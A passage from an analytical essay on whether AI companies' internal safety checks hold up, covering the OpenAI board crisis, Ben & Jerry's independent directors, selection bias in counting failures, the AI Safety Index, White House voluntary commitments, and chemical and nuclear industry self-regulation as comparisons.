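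The staff letter at OpenAI gave other reasons. Fan and Nguyen report that the signatories accused the directors of damaging the company's mission and said they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Staff could have written this because they had a fortune at stake or simply because they thought the dismissal was reckless. The directors had not given staff or investors a detailed explanation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* admits that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is speculation.

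The chapter also considers how companies could pay employees without creating the problem. One proposal is to tie the number of shares employees receive to whether the company meets safety goals, usually over three years. Someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had itself drifted might score it too generously. Shares that vest in three years also give a researcher little reason to worry about a danger that may take ten years to appear.

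Another proposal is for the company to borrow the money, so that it can pay its staff and suppliers in cash. A lender might accept a low interest rate if the debt would turn into shares should the founders abandon their mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. Advanced AI costs so much that it would be hard to find enough such lenders. The closest any of these companies has come to this is Meta's use of privacy in its engineers' performance evaluations.

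The most serious objection to the drift explanation is that thirteen of the twenty checks belonged to Google (including DeepMind), Microsoft or Meta. None of these companies has a body with the legal power to put a public mission ahead of profit. They are ordinary businesses whose managers could close a team or rewrite a policy as part of their normal work. Drift towards profit may explain how a company loses a mission it once took seriously, but it isn't needed to explain the decisions of a company that pursued profit all along.

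### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter agree that the people who guard a company's mission may be too timid, but they also make the less familiar argument that guardians can be too bold. They define a guardian as someone who can override investors for the sake of a mission and whom investors did not choose. No pay scheme can reward guardians for doing the job well, because nobody can measure benefit to humanity the way they measure profit. If investors also cannot dismiss them, guardians are "agents without principals", free to damage both the business and the mission.

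Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000, is the main example. Nine of the eleven seats on its board belonged to independent directors who protected its social mission and chose their own successors. Unilever filled the other two, appointed the chief executive and controlled the company's finances and operations.

This arrangement may have worked well for a time. According to the directors, in 2008 Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after they objected that closing it would devastate the local economy. If their account is accurate, internal oversight prevented the closure with little public notice.

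The public break came in July 2021, when the board announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to sales in the occupied West Bank. Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6%, a loss of almost $10 billion in market value, but the company had also published disappointing results around the same time. Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, though more unrelated events could have affected the price over that longer period. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares.

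In June 2022 Unilever made Zinger the owner of the business there, with the Hebrew and Arabic rights to the brand. The directors had harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of what they themselves wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

The owners later weakened the directors. In June 2025, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which it had given about $5 million a year. It then moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited directors to nine years of service, which made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct.

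On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in their legal challenge and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The directors may still contest the new eligibility rules. If they lose, the owner will have removed supposedly irremovable directors by changing the bylaws.

OpenAI is the other example of double trouble. Fried and Reiter report that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, and that one director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board’s mission". Altman's return and the departures that followed were the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

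Fried and Reiter think guardians would be more careful if a large majority of investors could remove them, because they would avoid decisions that such a majority would strongly oppose. They expect this power to rarely do harm, because investors are unlikely to unite against guardians when humanity is really in danger, and would fear public criticism or government action if they did. They think it would mainly restrain guardians who were being unreasonable.

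This reasoning is plausible if everyone can see the danger, but in most disputes over AI, people disagree about whether the danger is real. A director who acts before there is clear proof may look unreasonable to investors even if she is right. The power to remove her would then discourage the kind of decision the company appointed her to make.

When Fried and Reiter were writing, Anthropic was the only one of the three companies whose shareholders could remove its guardians. Its trustees were also weaker in other ways. Under the charter they examined, some board decisions could require either 61% of the directors or the consent of a director chosen by investors, and the trust's four of seven seats are only 57%. Anthropic has avoided a public crisis, but Fried and Reiter say they do not know which feature, if any, is responsible.

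On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees have held the power to remove the trustees since the share sale. The trustees still have a reason to be careful, but now it is to avoid offending the people they are supposed to restrain. Any resulting moderation may protect the founders' plans more than the investors' money.

Other cases give the theory mixed support. The 2025 structure still protects OpenAI's nonprofit directors from investors, and they have not repeated the events of 2023. Fried and Reiter do not expect a repeat soon, because the company chose new directors, rivals have caught up, and engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. DeepMind's ethics board had great power on paper but seems to have done nothing, which supports the older worry that overseers will be too timid.

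Critics can fairly object that the sample has only three cases and that Ben & Jerry's is an ice cream company, whose dispute over Israel was not about whether its product was dangerous. Weak directors at an AI company might let it release something that kills people, which is far worse than an ice cream maker neglecting a good cause, so society may be willing to accept some overreach to prevent it. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI could be a major threat, and they take no position on whether OpenAI should have irremovable guardians. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss, which is a reason to treat their judgements of the people involved with some care.

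Fried and Reiter's sample is small partly because it excludes Hershey, a chocolate maker controlled by trustees who choose one another, and Novo Nordisk, a drug company controlled by a self-governing foundation. They leave both out because the guardians' charitable work depends on the company's profits, so guardians and investors want much the same thing. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves only the companies where conflict was most likely. Two crises among three such companies are a warning, but three companies are too few to estimate a failure rate for others.

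OpenAI is also difficult to use as evidence because the same episode has been read in two ways. Fried and Reiter see it as showing the harm done by directors who answered to nobody, while *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats it as an example of how staff and suppliers can defeat a board. Both descriptions are accurate. If investors had been able to remove the directors, the directors might never have tried to dismiss Altman. The company would have been calmer, but this change alone would have left Altman in charge and the board no better at restraining him.

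### Leaders and their positions

Hassabis's view that trust matters more than governance structures suggests another explanation, that companies do what their leaders want and what their positions allow. If so, leaders under the same formal structure would behave differently if their values differed, and a leader who wanted something badly enough would get it under almost any structure.

The responses to the Pentagon's demands in 2026 are the best evidence for this. Anthropic refused terms that OpenAI accepted, although OpenAI's structure was at least as strong on paper. At xAI, the chatbot became as unrestrained as Musk seemed to want. Ben & Jerry's also fits well. Its governing documents hardly changed between 2000 and 2021, but Mittal became chair in 2018, and the open conflict began three years later. Fried and Reiter blame the directors' protection from removal, but the directors had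 the same protection during two decades of public calm.

Several cases do not fit an explanation based on the leader's character. Pichai ran Google in 2018, when it gave up Maven, and in 2026, when it signed the classified agreement. His character may have changed in eight years, but changes in the workforce, the competition and the government's behaviour are easier to document. Amodei led Anthropic both when it promised to pause and when it withdrew the promise. The law prevented Zuckerberg from abolishing the privacy reviews, although he was free to close two voluntary teams.

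DeepMind is a useful test because its leaders wanted a stronger check than their owner would allow. Their position mattered more than their character. But a leader's position consists largely of votes, ownership and the power to appoint people, which are parts of a company's structure. So the explanation based on leaders works best when it includes structure, which it was supposed to replace.

Explaining a company's caution by its leaders' character can become circular, because an observer may have inferred their character from that caution. Avoiding this requires evidence of what the leaders wanted beforehand. John Montgomery's recorded remarks about pressure from Microsoft's executives and Musk's public complaints about Grok are evidence of that kind. For most of the other decisions, outsiders have only the result and what the leaders said about it later.

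The practical objection to relying on a good leader is that leaders leave, as DeepMind found when Page stepped down. Even a leader who stays may change her mind or lose influence. Fried told Gioino that anyone who designs a company's governance has to "imagine successors who are not as congenial". He was talking about OpenAI's directors, but the advice also applies to chief executives. A good leader may be a company's best protection for now, but the public has no say in who the next one will be.

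Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. The committee would survive a change of chief executive, which an informal understanding between two people may not. But whoever controlled the board could still fill the committee with agreeable members unless the law also covered appointments. According to Gioino, Altman selected OpenAI's current directors himself.

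Anthropic may eventually provide a better test of the three explanations, because each leads to a different expectation there. If staff with valuable shares are the main danger, Anthropic's employees should side with the founders when the trust's directors try to stop an important product. If the power of removal makes guardians cautious, the directors will probably back down before any vote, which outsiders could easily mistake for agreement. If leadership matters most, the trust may have little to do while the present founders remain, and the difficult period will begin when others replace them.

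## How far the cases support a general conclusion

Theories about why internal checks fail start from the known cases, which are not a random sample. Measuring how often AI companies' checks fail would require a list of every occasion on which upholding a check meant a sacrifice for the company, including those the company settled in private. No such list exists. The known cases are the ones that were reported in a newspaper, came up in court or were published on a company's own website, and simply counting them can mislead in several ways.

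### Why counting failures misleads

The main problem is a selection effect, because people are more likely to notice some kinds of case than others. A dismissed researcher can talk to reporters, and a company that cancels an ethics council has to say something about it. When a reviewer persuades colleagues to drop a bad idea, usually nobody outside the company hears of it. Microsoft gave up some sales on the advice of its Aether committee, but these cannot appear in a list of cases because the company never named the customers.

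Some failures stay hidden too. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status 15 months before CNBC noticed, and Microsoft's unapproved chatbot tests in India stayed secret for about a year and a half. Companies also publicise their successes, as Microsoft does in its yearly reports. The known cases probably still over-represent failures, because a quarrel makes a better story than a corrected product, but nobody knows by how much.

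The cases are also less independent than they look. Eight of the twenty checks belonged to Google or DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman and Reid Hoffman were both involved in events at DeepMind, Inflection and Microsoft, and Elon Musk was involved in events at DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. One case can also affect the next. Google closed many of its staff mailing lists after the Maven protest, which made the 2026 protest harder to organise.

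Finally, people often decide what counts as a failure after they know the outcome. In October 2023, OpenAI's board would have ranked high on most lists of strong checks. The choice of measure also matters, since Microsoft's closure of its ethics and society team is a failure if one counts teams but arguably a success if one counts reviewers. A fair count would need a definition of failure set beforehand and ideally a judge who did not know the outcomes, but such a judge would be almost impossible to find for cases this famous.

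### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented rates shows how much these problems can matter. Suppose checks fail in 90% of costly tests if the general conclusion is true, and in 50% if it is not. Someone collects eight cases and finds the check failed in seven.

A failure is 1.8 times as likely if the conclusion is true (0.9 ÷ 0.5), and a success is only 0.2 times as likely (0.1 ÷ 0.5). If the cases are independent, these numbers can be multiplied together:

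1.8⁷ × 0.2 = 61.2 × 0.2 ≈ 12.2

The eight cases are therefore about 12 times as likely if the general conclusion is true as if it is false. A reader who began 50% sure of it should now be about 92% sure.

This assumes that successes become public as often as failures. Suppose instead that the press reports 90% of failures and 20% of successes. The reader sees only the reported cases, so the relevant figure is how many of those would be failures under each assumption.

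| | If the conclusion is true | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Check gives way and the press reports it | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Check holds and the press reports it | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Failures as a share of reported cases | 0.81 ÷ 0.83 = 97.6% | 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 81.8% |

A reported failure is now only 1.19 times as likely if the conclusion is true (97.6 ÷ 81.8), because the reader would see mostly failures either way. A reported success is 0.13 times as likely (2.4 ÷ 18.2). Using unrounded figures, seven of the first and one of the second give:

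1.193⁷ × 0.1325 = 3.43 × 0.1325 ≈ 0.46

In this example, failures are 4.5 times as likely as successes to be reported, so the same eight cases now count slightly against the general conclusion, at 0.46 to 1. Even if checks held half the time, a reader would expect six or seven of every eight reported cases to be failures. The evidence would be neutral if failures were about 2.7 times as likely as successes to be reported.

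Suppose that three of the seven failures happened at Google, under the same managers and for the same reasons. Counting them as one leaves five failures and one success. The support then falls from 12:1 to about 3.8:1 (1.8⁵ × 0.2) without the correction for reporting, and from 0.46:1 to 0.32:1 with it. Merging the Google cases weakens the general conclusion in both versions because it removes two failures and keeps the only success.

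The real record is more mixed than the invented one. Of the eight checks that clearly met a costly test, five failed and three held. With the invented rates and no correction for reporting, that record counts against a 90% failure rate by between 6 and 7 to 1. But each of the three that held had special help, such as the federal order behind Meta's privacy reviews. Excluding them for that reason leaves five failures in five cases, which favours the general conclusion by 19 to 1, or by 2.4 to 1 after the correction for reporting.

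The classification of three cases affects the calculation more than anything else. Anyone who discounts the successes because of special circumstances should look for them among the failures too. For example, OpenAI's directors never gave staff a detailed explanation for dismissing Altman. The result also depends on what "usually" means. If the general conclusion claims only that checks give way 70% of the time, five failures and three successes favor it over a 50% rate by about 1.2 to 1, which is hardly a difference.

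### The AI Safety Index

Researchers can avoid part of the selection problem by choosing the companies first and asking the same questions about each. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine developers, chosen mainly for the capability of their models, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, using written criteria for each grade. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

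| Company | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The governance grade is narrower than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth concerns legal structure. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual structures, but they are also the only two of the nine companies to have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy is reasonable on paper, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

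The experts' comments on safety frameworks are more useful here, because several concern who can override a check. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, although the safety committee of its controlling nonprofit can separately halt a release. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over such decisions, and xAI's does not specify who makes them. The experts did not look only at companies that had already had a scandal, so these faults are better evidence of a general pattern than another resignation would be.

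The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the five companies in the index with a published framework, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. This is the index's strongest evidence for the general conclusion. But the four decisions were not independent. One expert complained that every developer's framework lets it apply the rules more loosely when competitors are lax, so one company's retreat gives the others a reason to follow. The companies also loosened these promises before any model had tested them.

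The institute graded eight companies in both December 2025 and July. Four received a lower overall grade in July, and only Meta received a higher one. Changes in the method may explain part of this, since the institute had added a panel member and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use.

### What the Chinese companies' grades mean

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored badly partly because they have published no safety framework of their own. The institute warns against interpreting this the same way as for an American company. Chinese developers must register their algorithms, assess the security of their services before release and label AI-generated content. Regulators can suspend a service, revoke a licence or impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Technical standards that are formally voluntary also have some force, because officials refer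 to them when judging whether a company has obeyed the binding rules.

Chinese AI companies rely much less on self-regulation, so they have less reason to make voluntary promises. China also has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, which probably lowers the companies' governance grades. Their low scores are therefore poor evidence that self-regulation fails.

The cases also do not show that state regulation makes up for weak internal oversight. No binding Chinese rule explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models, and the experts said that deferring completely to government guidance is an inadequate way to handle those risks. The French company Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the world's most demanding AI rules. The American companies also sell their models in Europe, so comparing companies by where they are based is a poor way to measure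 what the law achieves.

### Limits of a scorecard

The index depends mostly on public documents. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. It sent a survey to all nine companies, and four of the five lowest scorers (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer. Companies that neglect safety may be less willing to answer questions about it, or not answering may have lowered their grades.

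The institute also campaigns for stronger rules on AI, which creates a risk of bias. It reduces that risk by using outside experts and publishing the evidence they saw, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. Its report concludes that the credibility of AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance". That may be right, but the grades do not establish it, because they do not compare self-regulated companies with similar companies under outside control.

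### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two team members scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

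The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, Inflection 37% and Apple 13%. This wide range suggests that voluntary promises are not all equally empty, but even OpenAI had no public evidence for five of the thirty points, which is a reason for caution about relying on them.

Companies did best where keeping the promise helped sell the product. All sixteen reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the government, and eight companies scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report weaknesses. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but this cannot be right if, as that section also says, eleven scored zero and none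 received full marks.) Secrecy about security is partly justified, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief.

One question in Wang and colleagues' scoring bears directly on responsible-AI teams. The White House text committed companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", and a company earned a point if it identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Inflection had by then lost most of its staff to Microsoft, so its published material was a poor guide to its condition. Microsoft did not earn the point, although its reviewers were already requiring changes to products before launch.

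The scoring could be generous too. Companies with no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups. The researchers gave such credit even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. The following August, Reuters published Meta's rules on romantic chats with children.

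The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. A company may have tested its models because it promised to or because it would have done so anyway, and the White House created no way to check. Like the AI Safety Index, the study treats companies more evenly than a list of scandals does. But few of its questions cover situations where keeping a commitment would be costly, so a company could score 100% without ever having given up a profitable product.

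### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

Older industries have longer records of self-regulation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify the results. By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

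That year the management researchers King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme had worked. They had data that researchers studying AI companies lack, because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

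When Responsible Care began, its members polluted more than comparable companies outside it, and they improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox were cautious about the slower improvement, because it stopped being statistically significant when they allowed for lasting differences between companies. They were more confident that membership had not made companies improve faster.

They attributed the failure to opportunism. A dirty company could join to share the programme's good reputation (economists call this adverse selection) and then make little effort, since nobody checked (moral hazard). The programme might even have made such companies harder to identify by making all its members look alike.

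The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The association could have presented this as proof that Responsible Care worked, and only the comparison with non-members showed otherwise. Similar caution is needed when AI companies cite longer safety policies or larger review teams as evidence that their checks are effective.

King and Lenox stress that they studied a single case and that members may simply have reported their emissions more honestly. The programme, Responsible Care, also changed afterwards. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender saying that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research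 with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He had concluded that effective programmes need impartial evaluation, often by outsiders, and pressure on members from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Its inspectors, joined by staff from other utilities, visit each plant and judge how well the company runs it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, describing this process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." It also says the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO began, though the regulator and better engineering may deserve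 some of the credit.

INPO has no legal authority over its members, but a great deal of pressure stands behind it:

- The NRC can inspect a plant and close it. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.
- Insurers use INPO's ratings when they set premiums, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.
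- Utilities have a strong interest in each other's conduct, because one bad accident could turn the public against all of them. Devanney adds that under American liability law they in effect insure one another.

Safety also saved nuclear plants money. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and 1998 research at MIT linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Following INPO's advice was therefore less of a financial sacrifice than it may appear, which makes it a weaker test of whether companies will accept oversight at their own expense.

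The GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that the regulator, the NRC, did not routinely use evaluations by INPO, the industry's own body, in place of its own inspections. But about twelve times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings were confidential, so the public could not see them. James Ellis, who ran INPO, described self-regulation in his slides as "not perfect and not sufficient".

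After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the staff of a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling and reached a similar view. Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010) reports that they wanted the body to audit companies independently and to have the power to reward and punish them, but thought it would work only alongside a strong federal regulator.

INPO's model may not suit newcomers. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Several told him that they might join or that it was too early to decide. Most of the new developers have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that persuaded older companies.

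Like the nuclear utilities, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster at one could damage the others. But the utilities faced little competition, while AI companies are racing each other. The utilities also needed a federal licence to operate, and a regulator with its own inspectors could check what INPO told it. Most AI companies' promises look more like early Responsible Care, which also lacked outside verification. Two programmes are still far too few to show how often such programmes succeed across industries. People also study these two because one was a prominent disappointment and the other a prominent success, so the selection effect remains.

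### From single companies to the whole industry

Both programmes were agreements among companies, whereas most of the AI cases concern one company's efforts to restrain itself. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry rather than on the company responsible. Each company is then tempted to let the others make the effort, a problem called free riding. Even a strong safety board within one company cannot solve this problem.

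Good checks at individual companies may not be enough, as another invented example shows. Suppose ten developers each face one decision about releasing a dangerous model, and each has a check that holds 90% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A 90% success rate would be quite good for harms that companies cause separately, such as rude chatbots, but if a single company could cause a catastrophe, the industry would probably fail to prevent it even though nearly every check worked.

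Conversely, companies with weak internal checks might still regulate each other effectively if they had inspectors and a penalty too serious to ignore. Nuclear utilities did not need ethics boards that could overrule their chief executives to make INPO work. Even if every AI company's internal check had failed, that alone would not prove that an industry body must fail too.

There is little direct evidence about such a body for AI. The closest example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. Wang and colleagues found that its six members averaged 74% on the White House commitments, against 41% for the other ten companies. The forum looks better than Responsible Care, whose members polluted more than their rivals. But Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their results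 cannot show whether the forum improved its members or attracted companies that already published more.

The big developers now say they want some restraint that applies to all of them at once. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause advanced AI development, and Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each of these offers depended on companies in several countries stopping together, on terms that everyone could verify, and that nobody offered to stop first. By September, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026), both companies were calling for outside checks while building private oversight systems. Neither company's past conduct can show whether its rivals would keep an agreement to pause, or who would catch them if they broke it.
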